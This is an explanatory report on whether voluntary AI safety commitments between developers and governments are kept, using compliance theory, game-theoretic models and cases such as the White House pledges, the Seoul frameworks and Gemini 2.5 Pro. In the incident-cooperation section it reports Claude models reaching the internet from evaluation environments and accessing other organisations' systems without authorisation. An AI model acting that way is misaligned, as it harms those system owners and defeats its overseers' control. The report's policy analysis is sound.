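# Are non-binding commitments between AI developers and governments kept?

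## What have AI developers and governments promised each other, and what does "non-binding" mean?

Since 2023, governments have dealt with the companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, largely through voluntary promises. Companies have promised to test new models before release, show them to government scientists early and protect them from theft. The US government has promised companies that they can choose whether to take part. Almost all of these promises are non-binding, which means a court would not enforce them, so each side has to trust the other to keep them.

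One of these promises was in doubt within ten days. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invited developers to give federal agencies access to their strongest new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register, rules out reading the scheme as a mandatory licence or permit. By 12 June, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, the arrangement was no longer voluntary in practice. The government had had little reason to abandon its hands-off policy until a company released a model that officials feared. That month it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from the developer Anthropic, a step that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called chaotic. *Controlling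 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, mentions that Anthropic was required to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Whether the government broke its word depends on how one reads the order. Read literally, section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, and section 5(c) denies everyone a right to sue over the order. Officials could therefore restrict Fable 5 under another law without contradicting the text. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues instead that the order in effect set up a licensing system, citing as proof that officials revoked access to Fable and then apparently had OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies. The literal reading is probably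 right as law, but a developer deciding in early June whether to join a voluntary scheme could still reasonably have expected more from it.

A non-binding commitment is a promise that its parties do not intend to be enforceable as a contract, law or treaty. A party complies if it does what it promised, whether or not it did so because of the promise.

### Who can enforce what

A pledge is the loosest form of commitment. One or more companies announce what they will do, and nobody gains the right to hold them to it. Seven companies made such pledges in July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials undertook to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and to pursue legislation separately. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point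 out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the pledges. They count the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the 2024 summit in Seoul, among the other voluntary measures of this period. When Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety in September 2026, Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. A regulator can sometimes treat a false public promise as deception, but a complaint about misleading the public does not make the company keep its promise.

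A memorandum of understanding records what two or more parties intend to do together. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* ends with a typical clause stating that the document is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase means that if OpenAI and a ministry also signed a contract, a court would enforce it regardless of the memorandum. The Australian Government (2026) similarly describes its memorandum with Anthropic as a statement of "shared understanding and intent". Governments also sign memoranda with one another. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum on developing tests for advanced models, and the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK covers, among other things, exports of chips,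 data centres and models.

Whether a testing agreement is legally binding depends on its wording. The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, announced its first two agreements in August 2024. NIST, its parent agency, described them as memoranda in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and Jackson (2024) classed them as not legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST announced more agreements in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that participation in these is also voluntary and that CAISI lacks permanent legal standing. CAISI would have little legal basis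 for suing one of the companies if it withheld a model.

For states, a political declaration is the equivalent of a pledge. The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced one with 28 signatories. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarises its focus as AI safety and equitable access. If a government ignores such a declaration, the others may complain, but no tribunal will take the case.

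Contracts, licensing requirements and treaties can be enforced. Either party to a contract can sue the other, usually for money and occasionally for an order to perform. A licence is a permission that the law requires before a person or company may act. The state enforces this requirement by refusing or withdrawing licences and by penalising anyone who acts without one. Officials cannot create a licensing requirement just by announcing it. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the June order could not lawfully have set up a licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. A treaty binds states under international law. If one state breaks it, another party can demand performance, take lawful countermeasures or go to an international court if both states accept its jurisdiction. AI companies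 do not normally become parties to treaties.

### The main undertakings since 2023

Seven documents or sets of documents carry most of what AI developers and governments have promised in this way.

| Date | Undertaking | Parties | Promise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, share information on risks, protect model weights | Wang and colleagues |
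| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 signatories | A common focus on AI safety and equitable access | MeriTalk |
| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | AI companies | Voluntary safety measures for frontier models | Wang and colleagues |
| August 2024 | First US testing memoranda | The later CAISI, with Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release | NIST |
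| May 2026 | New CAISI agreements | CAISI, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before release, later assessment and joint research | NIST |
| June 2026 | Voluntary US review framework | US agencies and any developer that opts in | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Federal Register |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of internal and external controls | Infosecurity Magazine |

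The later promises cover more of what the companies do internally. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and NIST reported that developers often give evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards so they can see what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 arrangements in the same period. Under the September accord, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive all the reports. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage in which the companies accept that these steps may become law and commit to them regardless.

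Companies have also signed different commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord, the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISI. Nvidia signed the accord but has no testing agreement with CAISI.

### Hosted models and transferred weights

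The value of a promise about access depends on what the developer hands over. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. A model has billions of weights, according to another Just Security article, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable computers. The law firm Slaughter and May singled out the weights as the part that hostile states or competitors would want to steal.

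Most customers never receive the model's weights. They send a request over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents, the model runs there, and they get back only the answer. Because every request goes through those servers, the developer can close one account, block a country or take the model offline for everybody, and the change takes effect at the next request.

A recipient of a model's weights stores them as a file on its own machines and can run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer may stop sending improved versions, or sue if a contract forbids further use, but it cannot switch the model off. Even if the recipient returns the file and deletes it from one machine, it may have kept a copy on another. In an intermediate arrangement, a developer can install its model on machines inside a customer's building and keep control of the model for as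 long as it controls those machines.

Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download, and can't recall them afterward. The White House left open models out of its voluntary framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to suit Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China.

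Access revocation means withdrawing a user's, agency's or country's ability to use a model. One example is the June 2026 ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which could take effect because users accessed the model through servers and had no copy of their own.

Model handback is the return of a transferred model, or the deletion of every copy, when an arrangement ends. Suppose a developer sent the weights of a model without safeguards to a government laboratory for classified testing. Handback would require the laboratory to wipe the test machines, the backups and any copies other agencies had made, and the developer would have few ways to check. The June order's conditions for government access include confidentiality, cybersecurity, limits on use and nondisclosure, but not return or deletion.

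Incident cooperation means telling affected parties and governments about an AI failure and helping to investigate it. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Helping to investigate is harder than publishing such a report, because the owners of those systems may also want logs, dates and time with engineers who can explain what the model did.

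### Three questions for every case

Before counting a promise as kept or broken, one has to know exactly what the party promised, whether keeping the promise meant giving something up, and whether the party faced a threat of consequences for breaking it.

The wording of a commitment affects what it covers and whether outsiders can check that it was kept. Wang and colleagues note that the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the named examples. A company could therefore release a less powerful new model that the commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The text still gave no clear test of fulfilment, so Wang and colleagues had to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could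 score anyone. The White House finalised the 2026 review framework in August but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not compare anyone's conduct with its terms.

It is harder to establish whether a party ever had to give up money, time, secrecy or advantage to keep a promise. Slaughter and May observed that the companies behind the 2023 pledge on testing would already test their models before release. If so, their later testing is weak evidence that the pledge influenced them. This selection effect, in which parties tend to promise only what they would have done anyway, makes compliance look high.

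Early government access is a better test because it delays releases. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) examined a draft of the June order with a 90-day window. They called the window a real burden because a laboratory that takes part releases its models later than one that does not, and they noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Trump called off the signing of that draft about three hours before the ceremony, saying that it might get in the way of the US lead over China. The version he signed in June had a 30-day window, so the voluntary commitment it offered developers involved a much shorter delay.

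A company may make a promise under a threat that the text never mentions. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the May 2026 agreements with CAISI came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review of models before release. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A company that signed in May may have wanted the testing, or it may have wanted to head off a law or avoid similar treatment, and the signature alone doesn't show which. By late summer, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, was calling the review framework voluntary in name only. The motive may hardly matter to an agency that only wants to examine a model before release, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the company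 will do next. A company that keeps a promise for fear of a law may stop once the law looks unlikely.

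## Why would anyone keep a promise that no court enforces?

Heading off a law is only one reason to keep a promise that no court enforces. Most theory about the other reasons comes from the study of international relations. States have long had to rely on one another's word, because even a binding treaty seldom has a court that can enforce it.

Parties usually leave a promise non-binding on purpose. The legal scholar Guzman found this puzzling because states have few ways to hold one another to their word, yet they often make their promises even less credible by choosing soft law, meaning commitments short of binding law, or by leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement. Convenience explains some of this, since an informal agreement needs no ratification, attracts less attention and is easier to revise or abandon. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add that states may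 prefer a looser commitment because it limits what they lose if one of them breaks it. So a party that asks for a non-binding text may just want to sign quickly, but it may also expect to want a way out.

### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

Guzman's book *How International Law Works* (2008) explains compliance through three incentives, which Thompson defines in a review. Reciprocity is the fear that others will stop cooperating. Retaliation is the fear that others will punish the breach. Reputation is the need to look trustworthy to find partners later. The theory assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for law, so it applies to companies with little adjustment.

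Reciprocity works best when each party supplies something the other wants. If a developer withheld a model from CAISI, the US testing body, CAISI could stop sharing what its scientists had learned about the weaknesses of earlier models. Retaliation goes further than ending the exchange. A government might, for example, cancel an unrelated contract.

Both incentives weaken as the number of parties grows. In the 2008 Opinio Juris blog post *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, a reviewer of Guzman's book noted that Guzman concedes this, and doubted that any of the three incentives explains compliance with the treaty that set up the court. Group promises are hard to police because the obvious response, breaking the promise in return, harms people who didn't break it. If one of six companies skipped a safety test that all six had pledged to run, the other five could skip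 theirs too, but the public would bear the harm and the first company might hardly be affected.

As Brewster reads Guzman's book, reputation is a major and perhaps the primary reason states follow international law, and it can pull them toward compliance when reciprocity and retaliation are too weak. A state known for breaking its word loses the benefits of joint projects.

How much a party loses by breaking a promise depends on what others conclude from it. Customers who care only whether a service works may not mind that its developer let down a foreign regulator. Observers also have to agree that a breach took place, and they often don't, as in the dispute over the June 2026 executive order and the ban on foreigners using Fable 5. And a new government may feel little need to protect its predecessor's reputation. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, recall that the United States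 sponsored more than a decade of negotiations on the law of the sea, and a new administration then derailed the result.

### Pressure from inside, and the wish to avoid law

Some of the pressure to keep a promise comes from a party's own people. Chayes and Chayes point out that large organisations run on routines, so once a rule exists, people follow it by default, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to work hard to persuade others. The people who negotiated a promise may also take its failure personally. In the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, many of the officials at its meetings had drafted the text, and breaking rules they had helped to write would have embarrassed them. Safety staff who wrote a company's testing pledge are in much the same position, and they can object internally or resign publicly. Voters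 and customers have less influence day to day because they first have to find out that the promise was broken.

Under such pressure, a party may keep a promise in name but narrow what it requires. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based defence, but leaving the treaty would have been politically damaging at home, so it tried to reinterpret the treaty instead. When Congress insisted on the traditional reading, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed, secret internal rules that no Soviet lawyer had seen. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

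A party may also keep a promise to avoid a binding rule. In the Nixon years, US steelmakers were demanding protection from Japanese competition, but GATT prohibited import quotas. American trade lawyers devised the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese producers limited their own sales to the United States. Washington imposed no official quota, but the producers could well have expected one if they had refused.

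Regulatory theory explains cooperation between firms and agencies in a similar way. According to *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, both sides can benefit from cooperating if the firm values future dealings with the agency enough to give up a short-term gain from evasion, and if the agency has suitable sanctions available. Rechtschaffen (2000) found that compliance with environmental law suffers when there are no meaningful sanctions. Too much coercion may backfire, however. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that outside sanctions weaken the parties' own willingness to perform, and suggest that the same could happen between states. If so, a government's threat of sanctions may be more effective when the government rarely carries it out.

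### When is breaking a promise worth it?

Game theorists study these incentives with repeated games, models in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, so how a party acts now affects how it is treated later. Suppose a party earns *c* in each period that cooperation continues and can make a one-time gain of *g* by breaking its promise. Its counterpart discovers the breach with probability *p* and, if it does, ends the cooperation for good. The party values a dollar in the next period at *d* dollars today, where *d* lies between 0 and 1.

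If the counterpart discovers the breach, the party loses *c* in the next period, worth *dc* today, then *c* in the period after that, worth *d*²*c*, and so on. The sum of this endless series is *dc* / (1 − *d*). Since the party suffers the loss only with probability *p*, it keeps the promise if

*p* × *d* × *c* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g*

Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from cooperating with a government, and *d* is 0.95. Its future cooperation is worth 0.95 × 10 / 0.05, or $190 million. If the government is certain to notice a breach, the developer will keep its promise when breaking it would gain $150 million, but not when it would gain $300 million. If the government notices only half the time, the expected loss from a breach falls to $95 million, so the developer will also break its promise for $150 million.

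These figures rest on the generous assumptions that the developer cares only about expected money, the yearly benefit never changes, and the government never forgives a breach. If the government resumed cooperation after five years, a breach it was certain to notice would cost the developer only about $43 million. The relationship might also end for other reasons, perhaps because an election brings in officials who close the programme. If the chance of that is 20 percent each year, *d* effectively falls to 0.76 and the future is worth about $32 million, even if the government never forgives.

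The incentives described above fit into this sum. Through reciprocity, a party that breaks its promise loses *c* from its counterpart. Reputation adds whatever other partners would withhold, and retaliation adds a penalty. The temptation *g* is the hardest quantity to know in advance. A developer that promises to delay a release gives up nothing on the day it signs, but may have to give up a great deal when a rival is a week from launching.

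In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier modelled informal promises as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Verdier found that such promises can last if the temptation to cheat is mild and the parties have something else to turn to if cooperation fails.

### Is high compliance good news?

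Scholars disagree about how much of this calculation happens in practice. Chayes and Chayes think that governments generally try to keep their agreements and seldom break them on purpose. They offer this as a working assumption because they don't believe anyone can measure overall compliance. For example, they ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

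One view is that most breaches have causes other than bad faith. The wording may leave room for honest disagreement, or the promised change may need years to take effect. Sometimes a government lacks the staff, money or expertise to do what it agreed to do. Four years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals was signed, only about half the member states had fully reported their annual consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. On this view, the right response to a breach is usually consultation and assistance, and an agreement can tolerate some breaches, much as a speed limit can still work when some drivers exceed it by ten miles an hour.

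Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves much less than it seems to. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a rival district that has cut none. Both districts' orchestras make very few, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

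Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break, so the selection effect applies to states too. Correcting for it requires knowing how difficult the promise was to keep. Downs and colleagues call this depth, and define it as how far an agreement requires a party to depart from what it would have done without one.

The more an agreement requires states to change their behaviour, the heavier the punishment needed to deter cheating. Downs and colleagues modelled two states that would each charge a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty, with a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that each state values the next period's gains at 95 percent of the current period's. The threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Larger cuts require longer suspensions, and beyond a cut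 of about 37 percent even the threat of a permanent suspension is not enough, because the gain from cheating has grown faster than the gain from the treaty.

Most of the treaties that Downs and colleagues examined appear to have required little change from governments. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When cooperation on trade deepened in the 1990s, governments also made punishment easier. Under the new World Trade Organization, a member that won a dispute would get permission to retaliate unless every member objected.

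They also found breaches that vague wording can't explain. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

Oil tankers are an especially useful case because the same industry faced two kinds of rule. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. An inspector could see whether a ship had the equipment, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule raised both the chance of being caught and the penalty, so it is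 unclear from this case how much each contributed.

A government may keep a promise that no court enforces because other governments press it to, as in a case Chayes and Chayes describe. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years without ever seriously considering leaving the treaty, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Persuasion worked, but not on its own, since the United States had tied the issue to progress on future arms agreements. Some observers also thought that American silence about earlier radars, up to 400 kilometres inside the border, had encouraged the Soviets to go further.

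Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The selection effect is also hard to measure, because no one can observe the deep agreements that governments avoided for lack of enforcement.

Downs and colleagues probably have the stronger case on non-binding promises. Chayes and Chayes rely partly on states' sense that they are legally obliged to obey their treaties, and a non-binding text creates no such obligation. The 2023 pledge on testing also fits Downs and colleagues' argument, because it apparently committed companies to little that they were not already doing. However, ambiguity also matters more for non-binding promises than for treaties, as the loose wording of the 2023 pledges showed.

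Promises may also rarely be hard to keep. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who reviewed two hundred years of US foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They take this as a sign that deliberate violation is uncommon. It may equally mean that most promises never became inconvenient enough to test anyone's willingness to comply.

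### What delivery does to leverage

The repeated-game condition treats the value of cooperation as fixed, but handing something over can change which side needs the other. Raymond Vernon described this process in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and the idea became known as the obsolescing bargain. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise it as a multinational company getting good terms at first, then losing bargaining power to the host government as its assets in the country turn into hostages. A mining company, for example, can insist on low taxes before it digs. Once it has spent a billion dollars on a shaft it can't move, the government can raise the tax, and the company will keep digging as long as the mine covers its running costs.

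The shift is not inevitable. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained how these companies and their hosts dealt with each other, but the bargain did not inherently tend to decay, whereas in mining and other extractive industries it does. This is probably because a factory keeps needing new designs, parts and export customers from its parent company, while a mine needs much less once it is built.

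Enforceable agreements can also protect whoever delivers first. According to *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, international investment agreements now protect investors from unwanted renegotiations, so governments have to get the original contract right. A developer that delivers first under a non-binding memorandum lacks this protection.

Before a developer transfers model weights to a government, it can refuse to hand them over until it is satisfied with the terms. Afterward, its main remaining leverage is the prospect of a better model next year. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the government is more exposed. Once a ministry has rebuilt its procedures around a hosted model, it can't easily switch to another, and the developer can raise the price or restrict the service.

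### What the theories predict for AI promises

Promises of access for testing should be the easiest to sustain. A developer and a testing agency deal with each other again with every new model, and the agency knows whether it has received one, so *p* is close to 1. The weak point is *g*, which may jump when a competitor is about to release a model. The developer would then be more likely to shorten the test or supply a less complete version than to withhold the model, because an open refusal is hard to defend. Downs and colleagues would give little weight to a long list of completed tests unless some of them had delayed a release.

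Revocation is just as visible, since users notice at once when a model stops working, so the promise depends on what the party that cuts off access would lose afterward. A large customer that can switch suppliers should be fairly safe, and much safer than a small agency or poorer country that depends on one hosted model. If a government orders the cut-off, few of the affected companies and users can retaliate. The promise should be weakest in what officials regard as an emergency, when the gain from acting looks large and they give little weight to future cooperation.

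The incentive to hand back a model is weak on almost every term. The arrangement is ending, so there may be little future cooperation to lose, and the developer may have no way to find a hidden copy. Even if the wider relationship were worth $190 million to the recipient, as in the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of discovery would reduce the expected loss from keeping the model to $19 million, which the recipient would weigh against the model's value. A recipient should be more willing to give up a model if it wants the next one from the same developer. It should also readily give up an outdated model it no longer wants, but that would not test whether it keeps its promises.

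The two sides of the compliance dispute predict different patterns in incident reporting. If Chayes and Chayes are right, late and missing reports should come mostly from developers with small staffs or from schemes that never define an incident, and should become rarer with practical help. If Downs and colleagues are right, large, well-staffed developers should also stay silent when a report would hurt them, especially if no outsider could have discovered the incident.

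## Have AI companies kept the safety pledges they made to governments?

The White House pledges of July 2023 were the first major safety promises that leading AI companies made to a government, so they have the longest record. A year after the signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI labs' safety work, thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in their systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such programs, called bug bounties, but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also appeared not to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mention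 this ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

OpenAI had promised to test its models, and it did test GPT-4o, but under commercial pressure. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company rushed its internal tests through in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The pledge set no minimum for how long or thorough the tests had to be.

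### Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed, using 30 indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

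One indicator is based on a promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". A company scored 1 only if it showed publicly that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data. Anthropic scored 0 because its published policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention weights. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had described access controls for their models, scored 1.

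The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. Average scores varied more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64% |
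| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The preprint's text lists eleven companies, including the data company Palantir, as scoring zero on protecting their model weights. A table in the preprint gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average score to 23 percent.

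All of these figures measure disclosure. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so and scored zero on them. This matters most for the weights, since a detailed account of a company's defences may help a thief. The 17 percent therefore probably underestimates what companies were doing. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify every zero, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three security measures, presumably without revealing much that would help a thief.

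Other features of the method raise the scores. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks by default for labelling such content. Without the four indicators on labelling, the overall average falls to about 47 percent. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child-safety groups, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody checked whether companies did what their documents described. The average therefore probably understates what companies did about security and overstates some of what they did in other areas, so the 52 percent figure is not a rate of compliance.

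The good scores are also hard to attribute to the pledges. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing memoranda.

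### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check in at least one respect, because they had a deadline. Each company was to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France. According to an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), a company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

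Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later rose to 20. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline for publishing a policy as 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at one point showed 11 signatories with a published policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose policy was a draft. Seven had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

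Few of the companies that missed the deadline caught up. By November 2025, nine months later, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax signed after the original 16, so they had less time to prepare. IBM and Samsung had signed at the start, and both very likely had the staff to write a policy.

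*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks and found that more than half had announced them in 2025, so these companies either finished in the last six weeks before the deadline or missed it. This cluster of publications around the deadline is some evidence that the promise changed what companies did. The promise required little of Anthropic, which had published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

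The frameworks were often too vague to hold companies to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. But they also found that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions from such vague commitments, or to establish whether it had kept them. The Seoul text had said it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

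*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent reviews of whether companies follow their own frameworks, because this often remains unclear. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model and its safety tests. Google said the model outperformed its rivals on industry benchmarks, and within days anyone could use it for free.

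In the Seoul commitments, Google promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, and to explain how any outsiders, such as governments, were involved in assessing it. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production. When Fortune (2025) asked a few days later, a spokesperson mentioned testing before release, including internal testing. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google did not answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

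The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. It reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. PauseAI, the activist group that published the letter, argued that Google had violated the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly violated the promise to explain the role of governments. Google denied both violations. A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments", and said that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested the model. Google now named three of those other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and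 Vaultis, and said that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

The accusation about late reporting is weaker than it sounds, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model and nobody has shown that Google skipped its own safety tests. The promise to explain governments' involvement has no deadline either, but Google had no obvious reason to take five months over it, and reporters had asked in April. By the end of August, under pressure from parliamentarians and the press, Google had arguably given the promised explanation. Google is too large for a lack of staff or money to explain the delay. It had said it wanted to get the model to more people as soon as possible, and waiting for a full safety report might have held up the launch.

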